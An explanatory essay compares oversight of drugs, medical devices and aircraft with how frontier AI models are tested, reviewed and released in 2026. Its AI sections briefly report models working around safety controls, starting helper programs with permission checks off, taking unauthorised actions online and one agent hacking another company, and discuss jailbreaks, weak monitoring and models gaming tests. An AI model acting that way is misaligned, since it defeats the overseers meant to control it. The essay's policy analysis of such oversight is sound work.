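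The company-funded studies randomised patients and kept track of them about as well as the other studies did, and they were better at blinding. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues inferred a bias that the standard checklists for trial quality can't detect. A recent guideline on writing trial protocols, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, still relies on the team's figures.

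A company might also get better results because it drops weak drugs early and pays for large trials only of those likely to succeed. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same two psychiatric drugs but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three that Wyeth did not fund. Across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved. The result rests mainly on antidepressants, since there were too few trials of antipsychotics to show a clear effect.

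Oostrom also found that companies fund more effective drugs and test them against weaker rivals. Simple comparisons like those in the Cochrane review therefore mix the effect of funding with the effects of these two choices.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials, of which 364 (89%) favoured the sponsor's product. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so the share for trials in general is likely lower. Results were favourable in 92% of the trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Only five of the 409 trials made their data available to other researchers.

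*Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of heart and diabetes drugs, found no link between industry funding and the size of a drug's effect. But companies had funded 88% of the trials it examined, which left few others for comparison. When companies pay for nearly all the research in a field, it is hard to measure how much their interest affects the results.

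### Choices made before the trial

A sponsor can design a trial to favour its drug without breaking any rule of good method. It can compare the drug with a weak rival, or with a strong rival at the wrong dose. Too low a dose makes the rival look ineffective, and too high a dose causes more side effects in the patients who take it.

The choice of patients can matter as much. Oostrom describes a dispute over the herbal remedy St John's wort. In 1996 an analysis without company funding found that it worked better than a placebo for mild to moderate depression. A later trial backed by Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, found that the herb did not work for major depression. Its researchers complained that earlier studies had used inadequate doses of the standard antidepressants. Critics replied that the Pfizer trial had enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's supporters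 didn't expect it to help. Both findings could be correct, because they apply to patients with different severities of depression.

Sponsors can also choose an outcome that is easy to improve. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with each other or with other drugs. All but three reported only surrogate outcomes, so they could not show directly which drug prevented more heart attacks or deaths. Only 20 of the 95 articles that declared industry funding explained the sponsor's role in the trial.

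Oostrom tested how much some of these choices mattered for psychiatric drugs. Adjusting for dose, trial length, number of patients and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness hardly changed the effect of sponsorship. The test could not detect design choices that the articles didn't report. It also held the rival drug constant, so it could not measure how much companies gain by picking a weak rival.

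Unpublished trials explained much more of the sponsorship effect. Adding 77 of them reduced it by about 20%. Many more probably remain hidden, and Oostrom estimates that including them would remove between half and nine-tenths of the effect, though this depends on strong assumptions about their results. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse trials not registered before enrolling patients. Other rules and habits were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

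### Why the FDA's file was more complete than the journals

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched the medical journals for each trial and asked the companies about any they couldn't find. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated this for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013.

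| Trials | FDA's judgement | Published as a success | Published as unsuccessful | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs | 38 successful | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Older drugs | 36 failed or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Newer drugs | 15 successful | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer drugs | 15 failed | 2 | 7 | 6 |

According to the published articles on the older drugs, 94% of trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set of trials did, and the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

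The 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as a success did so by promoting a different result. Nine left out the failed main outcome, and two placed it below a more favorable result. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

An article that reports a failed trial can still mislead someone who reads only the abstract. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 antidepressant trials. Of the 52 that the FDA considered negative or questionable, journals published 25. Ten of these were reported as successes, and another five had abstracts concluding that the treatment worked. Someone reading only the abstracts would therefore have recognised just ten of the 52 as failures.

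The FDA avoided these errors because companies had to register the trials with it and submit the protocols before anyone knew the results. If an article later featured a different outcome, the agency could see that it had changed. A journal editor usually receives a finished manuscript and may never learn that a second trial failed.

Publication has improved since then. For the four newer drugs, journals reported 47% of the unsuccessful trials as unsuccessful, up from 11%, and exaggerated the drugs' effect by about a fifth. Reports on the two drugs approved in 2013 showed no such bias. Turner and colleagues credit trial registration and a 2007 law on reporting results, among other causes, but note that the government had left more than $5 billion in possible fines under that law uncollected. Four drugs are too few to establish a general trend.

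A complete record of a drug's trials protects patients only if the rule for approval uses all of it. The FDA approved one of the newer antidepressants, vilazodone, in 2011 after two successful trials. It also had the results of five unsuccessful trials, none of which appeared in a journal. A useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two trials out of two by luck, but about a 1 in 80 chance of passing at least two out of seven. The approval may still have been right, because trials of effective antidepressants often fail and some of the five had tested low doses. FDA staff could weigh all this, but doctors who relied on journals saw only the two successes.

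### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Merck had designed it to relieve arthritis pain while causing fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds than older drugs. To prove that advantage, the company ran a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. The results arrived in March 2000. Vioxx had halved the number of serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had suffered heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen.

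Merck said that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does, and that Vioxx did no harm. Naproxen was a sensible comparator for studying stomach effects, but without a placebo group, VIGOR could not show whether naproxen prevented heart attacks or Vioxx caused them. Still, Merck's explanation required naproxen to prevent 80% of heart attacks, and aspirin prevents fewer than half.

The article on VIGOR in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November reported 17 heart attacks among the Vioxx patients instead of 20. The researchers had stopped counting heart problems about a month before they stopped counting stomach problems, and the other three heart attacks happened between those two dates. The FDA received the full count and published it in February 2001 for a meeting of its advisory committee. The journal did not publish a formal expression of concern until December 2005.

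FDA staff knew about the heart attacks, but the warning did not appear on the label until April 2002, after long negotiations with Merck. Congress did not give the agency the power to order label changes for drugs already on sale until 2007. The agency could object to advertising, and in September 2001 it sent Merck a warning letter for playing down the heart risk. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry, finds that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a product is on the market.

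Merck was meanwhile testing whether Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps. About 2,600 people who had previously had polyps took either Vioxx or a placebo, in a trial meant to last three years. In September 2004 the trial's outside safety board recommended stopping it. Heart attacks, strokes and other problems linked to blood clots had affected 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. Naproxen could not explain that difference, because the comparison group had taken a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30.

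The rates in the polyp trial amount to about one extra case for every 140 people who take Vioxx for a year. At that rate, a trial that gives the drug to 500 people for 12 weeks would have less than one extra case on average, so short approval trials had little chance of revealing the danger. Some 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx by the time it was withdrawn. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and several colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because they applied the risks measured in studies to the number of prescriptions.

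Company-run trials can expose the dangers of a company's own drug. Both of the trials that exposed the danger of Vioxx were Merck's. But Merck was slow to accept what the first trial suggested, and for four and a half years the decision to keep selling the drug depended largely on the company's own reading of the evidence.

### Fees and deadlines

The FDA approved Vioxx right at its deadline for a decision, according to *News briefs*, a summary in a newsletter for clinicians. The agency did the same with the painkiller Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol, which also later left the market for safety reasons.

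These deadlines date from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency promised faster decisions in return. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90% of applications within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on reviewing new drugs in 2008, and their share has grown since.

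Company fees give the drug industry influence over the terms of FDA review, although they don't buy a favourable decision, because a company pays whether or not its drug is approved. Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, next in 2027, and the FDA first negotiates its targets with the companies. The AI Now Institute also objects that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to the firms that pay the fees. At Boeing, the people making findings were under pressure from their own managers, whereas FDA reviewers don't report to the drug company but work to deadlines that the industry helped to set.

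In March 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published a study of whether deadlines lead the FDA to make worse decisions. They compared drugs approved shortly before the deadline with drugs approved at other times, and counted how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The FDA could not reproduce their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted in July that the study had left out four or five black box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the revised rates, and Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* adds figures for a longer period.

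| Version of the study | Approved just before the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2008 | 14% had serious safety problems | 3% |
| Corrected, July 2008 | 15% | 5% |
| Corrected and extended to 2007 | 20% | 9.7% |

The gap remained about ten percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups fell from nearly five to about two. The corrected percentages represent few drugs (15% of 88 is 13, and 5% of the other 226 is 11), so a few errors in the data can change the result noticeably.

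An FDA official also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. The drugs approved much earlier may be the easy cases. If difficult applications take reviewers the full time, drugs approved at the deadline will have more problems even if nobody hurried.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same link over a longer period and with more measures of harm, including safety alerts. They suggest that reviewers under time pressure cut short the last stage of the review, when they settle label warnings and risk-management plans. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected the data set, adjusted more fully for differences between drugs, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had earlier written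 to dispute the first study, so neither side was neutral.

Evidence from another kind of deadline gives some support to the idea that decisions are rushed. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs than usual in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays. Drugs approved at these times had more adverse effects afterwards, including hospitalisations and deaths. Difficult applications might use up an official review period, but there is no obvious reason for their reviews to end just before Christmas.

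Faster review alone may do no harm. *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, which covered drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002, found no association between the length of a review and later serious side effects after adjusting for the drug's novelty and other factors. This is compatible with the findings on deadlines, because an agency with more staff can finish sooner without being careless, while a team that has fallen behind may rush its last few weeks. Since 2012, the FDA has started the review clock for novel drugs only after its 60-day check that the application is complete, which gives reviewers two more months.

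### Approval first, proof later

Some drugs reach patients before anyone has shown that they help. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases. A sponsor can get approval by showing an effect on a surrogate outcome that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

Once the drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry the confirmatory trial, which costs money and could end sales of a profitable product if the result is bad. Patients are also less willing to join a trial that might give them a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of those were behind their original schedule. Makena, a drug meant to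 prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until the FDA withdrew approval in 2023.

The best-known dispute concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from the American company Biogen. Biogen ran two large trials of identical design and stopped both in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. Later that year it announced that, with more data, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial still showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The FDA's own statistical reviewer was also unconvinced.

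The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, for a reason it had not put to the committee. The drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients, and the agency decided that removing it was reasonably likely to help them. Three committee members resigned. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to report the results of a confirmatory trial.

In this case the FDA had the full data, advice from an outside committee and a critical review by one of its own employees, but senior officials still accepted weak evidence. People who don't work for a company can also lose their independence from it. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely agency staff had worked with Biogen. They had written a joint briefing document with the company for the committee.

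Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, provided the check that worked, and it did so as a buyer. In April 2022 it limited coverage of aducanumab to patients in clinical trials, and few people could afford the drug without coverage. The AI Now Institute describes insurers and doctors as a second line of defence when the regulator hasn't been rigorous enough. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, so patients may never know whether the drug worked. By then Congress had allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

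### The certifier that the maker chose

In the European Union, private firms called notified bodies decide whether many medical devices may be sold. The manufacturer of a high-risk device, such as an implant, chooses a notified body and pays it to check the product's design file and the factory's quality controls. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate and the device can be sold across the EU. National governments authorise and supervise the notified bodies but don't approve each device.

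The use of notified bodies is medicine's closest parallel to the FAA's use of Boeing employees, because the company picks and pays the people who make the finding. Unlike the Boeing employees in an ODA unit, a notified body's staff don't answer to the manufacturer's managers. But a manufacturer can take its business to another notified body, while Boeing can't switch from the FAA to another regulator.

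Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, got its certificates from the German firm TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland audited the factory regularly but announced its visits in advance. Before the auditors arrived, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and prepared records showing the approved gel. The auditors examined documents and procedures but did not test the implants.

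French surgeons noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often. In March 2010 inspectors from the French regulator visited the factory, found the unapproved material and stopped sales. More than 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

TÜV Rheinland said, truthfully, that PIP had deceived it too. The courts had to decide how closely it should have checked PIP. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if it saw signs that a device might not comply. PIP's purchase records could have been such a sign, since the company had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made. A Paris appeal court found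 TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

An FDA inspector had visited the same factory in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell saltwater-filled implants in the United States. The agency sent the company a warning letter about serious manufacturing faults, yet the factory kept its European certificates for another decade. The visit concerned saltwater implants, so it doesn't show that the FDA would have discovered the silicone fraud.

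The EU's new rules on medical devices, which took effect in 2021, require notified bodies, the firms that certify manufacturers, to visit them unannounced at least once every five years and to test product samples. Manufacturers still choose and pay the firm that certifies them.

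## Who tests and who approves frontier AI in 2026

Frontier AI developers can release a model in the European Union, Britain or the United States without the kind of outside certificate that breast implant makers need before selling in the EU. They still largely do all four jobs of approval themselves, though outside testers now supply some of the evidence and several laws make developers publish what they do. In June 2026 the US government also forced a leading model off the market, but it used its powers over exports.

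### One release and its documents

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public. Vetted people and organisations could apply for Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards in areas such as biology. With each release, developers usually publish a system card that describes the model and the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model is more than 200 pages long.

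The requirement comes from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. No agency has to approve these thresholds, and Anthropic can change them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to CB-2 and to the threshold for AI that automates AI research.

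Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside evaluators tested several versions of the model, and the company says their results contributed to its risk judgements and its decision to launch. Anthropic's staff used the model before its public release, and the company monitored how it behaved. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model worked around safety controls or started helper programs with permission checks switched off. A drug company has to give the FDA 30 days to object before the first volunteer takes a new drug, but Anthropic itself conducts the review before internal deployment.

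Anthropic then judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) "low" instead of "very low". In a test of how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, a version without the usual safeguards scored in the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because scores seemed to have hit the test's ceiling and the people being influenced were simulated.

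Both reasons may be sound. But when a drug trial does badly on its main outcome, FDA reviewers, not the sponsor, decide whether that outcome was a poor measure, and they know what the sponsor promised to measure.

Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026), and on November 9 it replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). That made three releases in ten weeks. The FDA's experts take six to ten months to review one drug, so a regulator working at that pace would still have been reviewing the first model when the third came out.

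### Thresholds without pass marks

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews Anthropic's system cards in detail, describes the company's threshold judgements in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) as "a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the new model feels different enough from the last one. Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions are right.

One exercise from the November system card illustrates the complaint. Specialists used Mythos 5.2 on hard research problems. Of the 16 who worked on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model fell short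 of CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the decision.

The time savings are also estimates. A control group that attempted the same problem without the model would provide better evidence, for the same reason that a drug trial needs a control group.

A missing pass mark matters most when a result is close. Anthropic watches for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and it said in the Opus 5.5 system card that its measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. Mowshowitz reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, just short of a doubling, and possibly by as much as 3.

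In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Four days later Anthropic released Fable 5.2, having decided that the new model did not trigger its threshold for automated research either. Mowshowitz thought this decision was wrong. FDA reviewers who doubted that a drug met a requirement could hold up its approval, but METR can only publish its doubts.

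The third version of Anthropic's framework also dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot show that a model is safe enough. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety laws, included the change in a list of complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strong biological safeguards and the delay of an earlier Mythos model.

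Developers sometimes act against their commercial interest. The newsletter *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August after its own tests showed that the model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It also reports that OpenAI delayed a release later that month for a safety review and said it would slow its model development, after an agent it was testing had hacked another AI company. OpenAI, which had ordered the pause, also decided when it had done enough to end it, and has since released Astra models to the public.

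### What METR could check

Anthropic's August risk report argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its claims include that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. The report supports two of its eight main claims with narrower ones. Breaking the argument into claims helps outsiders identify where it fails.

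Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contains material that Anthropic removed before publication, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says the company's comments changed none of the conclusions.

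The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

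Limited capability becomes a weaker reason for confidence as models improve. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, Anthropic could use the same method to reach the same verdict about a later model and be wrong. The withheld examples resemble the failed antidepressant trials that were never published in journals. METR saw more than the public did, but it saw only the company's written argument, not the underlying data, which FDA statisticians would have had.

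METR had much better access for its work on automated research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. Readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check most of the evidence behind it.

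Outside review can change what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed the risk from AI agents that these companies use internally.

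In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, and called on other developers to do the same. He compared this to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that a bank cannot send its supervisors away, while Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

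These objections resemble the ones about Boeing's authorized representatives, who had legal authority to refuse a finding but were discouraged from doing so because Boeing paid their salaries. METR, by contrast, doesn't answer to Anthropic's managers and was willing to criticise the company in public, but Anthropic can release a model without its agreement.

More independence would not solve everything. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because developers don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on the existing tests only because training taught it to do well on them. AI evaluators have no standard for misalignment comparable to the drawing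 an aircraft inspector can check a part against.

### Government testers

Britain set up its AI Security Institute, a government research body, in 2023. The institute tests frontier models from several companies, often before release, focusing on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on these tests. The institute also runs its own experiments. In August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

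The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

Both bodies depend on the developers' cooperation, and neither can refuse a release. This reverses the arrangement for drugs, because government scientists produce some of the evidence and the company judges whether the model is safe enough to release. Government tests can still reveal a danger the developer missed, but they offer less protection against a developer that knows about a danger and considers it acceptable.

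### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act treats AI systems for sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applications, separately from general-purpose models such as Claude. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration that the system complies and puts the EU's conformity mark on it. This is self-certification in the strict sense, because no regulator delegates the task to the provider.

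The Act has separate provisions for the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can sign a code of practice, which sets out these duties in more detail, to show how they comply. Signatories write a safety framework in which they decide what level of risk is acceptable, and they send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time they release it. In many cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or have the model withdrawn.

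California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal deployment. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, the same maximum Congress set for aircraft makers that withhold safety information from the FAA.

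New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators first passed a version that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought the act close to California's law.

Under the California law, a company that breaks its own framework risks a fine, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once it is in the framework. But the company still writes the framework, and the risk of a fine gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and the European code. Calvin complains, among other things, that this framework is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei again cites the need for flexibility.

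President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary federal process for evaluating frontier models. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the order said it should not be read as a licensing scheme or a requirement for vetting before release. Within months, the government nonetheless took a model off the market.

### How Claude Fable left the market and came back

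In June 2026 Anthropic was expanding access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the first versions of those models. The White House responded with export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad but in this case barred foreign nationals from using the models even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans and concluded that it had to shut both models down for everyone. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software company Bike4Mind, dates the suspension to June 12.

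The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to the Cato Institute, another private company had raised the claim, and the public learned of it from the press. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that the model was safe. It also said the government had offered only verbal evidence. The two sides negotiated in private, and after some weeks the government lifted the controls. Fable came back with tighter safeguards that passed more requests to weaker models. OpenAI also delayed a new ChatGPT model that summer, reportedly at the White House's request.

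The Cato Institute objects that nobody outside the talks knew what had made Fable too dangerous to sell or what made it safe enough to return. It opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but thinks this episode was in some ways worse. The FDA has to act on technical grounds under a law Congress wrote, and a company can appeal its decisions. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no clear way to challenge the decision.

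Officials may have had good reasons for some of the secrecy, since publishing the details of a jailbreak could help people use it. But they could still have published a standard, or said afterwards which kind of test the new safeguards had passed. The government controlled release without first setting a requirement, and it published no finding that anyone could check. Even if it was right about Fable, other developers could learn very little from the case about how to make their own models acceptable.

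On September 29 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that a task force under Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, is working out how the government should deal with developers. The proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, covers the use of AI to develop new models, a form of internal deployment that outsiders can hardly observe.

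### What Congress might change

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are behind the proposal that comes closest to giving the government a say over release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises its terms from a Reuters report based on people close to the talks. Developers of the most capable models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text by mid-September and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts on testing and verification.

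Anthropic circulated its own draft in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October. The Next Web reported that under this draft evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Both proposals would override some state laws. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's draft as a variation on an existing bill, the Frontier Act, and doubts it would be better than no federal law, given how much state law it would displace. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

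| | Setting the requirement | Producing the evidence | Making the finding | Deciding on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California law | The developer, in a framework it must publish and follow | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| EU rules for the most powerful models | EU law and the code, with risk limits that the developer sets | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The developer; the Commission can run its own evaluation | The developer; the Commission can have a model withdrawn |
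| Senate draft | Congress, through a general duty | In dispute | The government, if it wants to block a model | The developer, unless the government blocks it |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress | The developer, with evaluators who need no licence | A court, if the government wants to block a model | The developer, unless the court agrees to a block |

Neither proposal would require approval of the kind the FDA now gives. Both resemble the drug law of 1938, which let a company sell a drug unless an official objected in time, so they would depend on alert and well-informed officials. Unlike aviation law, Anthropic's draft would also put the burden of proof on the government. Officials would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, probably with evidence mostly from the developer.

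In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It provides for audits of AI developers, which would add an outside check on the evidence and the findings. Experience with European notified bodies suggests that the audits' effectiveness would depend on who chose the auditors and what standard the auditors applied. The draft met opposition from industry, civil society groups and labour organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

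The Ban Superintelligence Act, as its title indicates, would prohibit a class of AI systems instead of approving systems one by one. Someone would still have to determine whether a particular system belonged to that class, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

None of these proposals had become law by late October 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

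## How much proof to demand before release

Lawmakers who let officials approve or block a product have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough. Officials can learn little about rare harms from testing alone, and more testing delays a product that may be useful.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a product fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If testers see no failures in n tests, they can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a particular operation. The rule works for more than about 30 tests, provided they are independent and representative of real use.

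If 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million later users would include about 1,000 cases. This calculation also assumes that doctors can tell which cases the drug caused. Heart attacks are common without any drug, so researchers needed a comparison group to show that Vioxx increased the risk.

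For an airliner, the FAA's hazard classes allow one catastrophic failure of a given type in a billion flight hours. Proving this by flying would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 34,000 years for ten test aircraft flying day and night.

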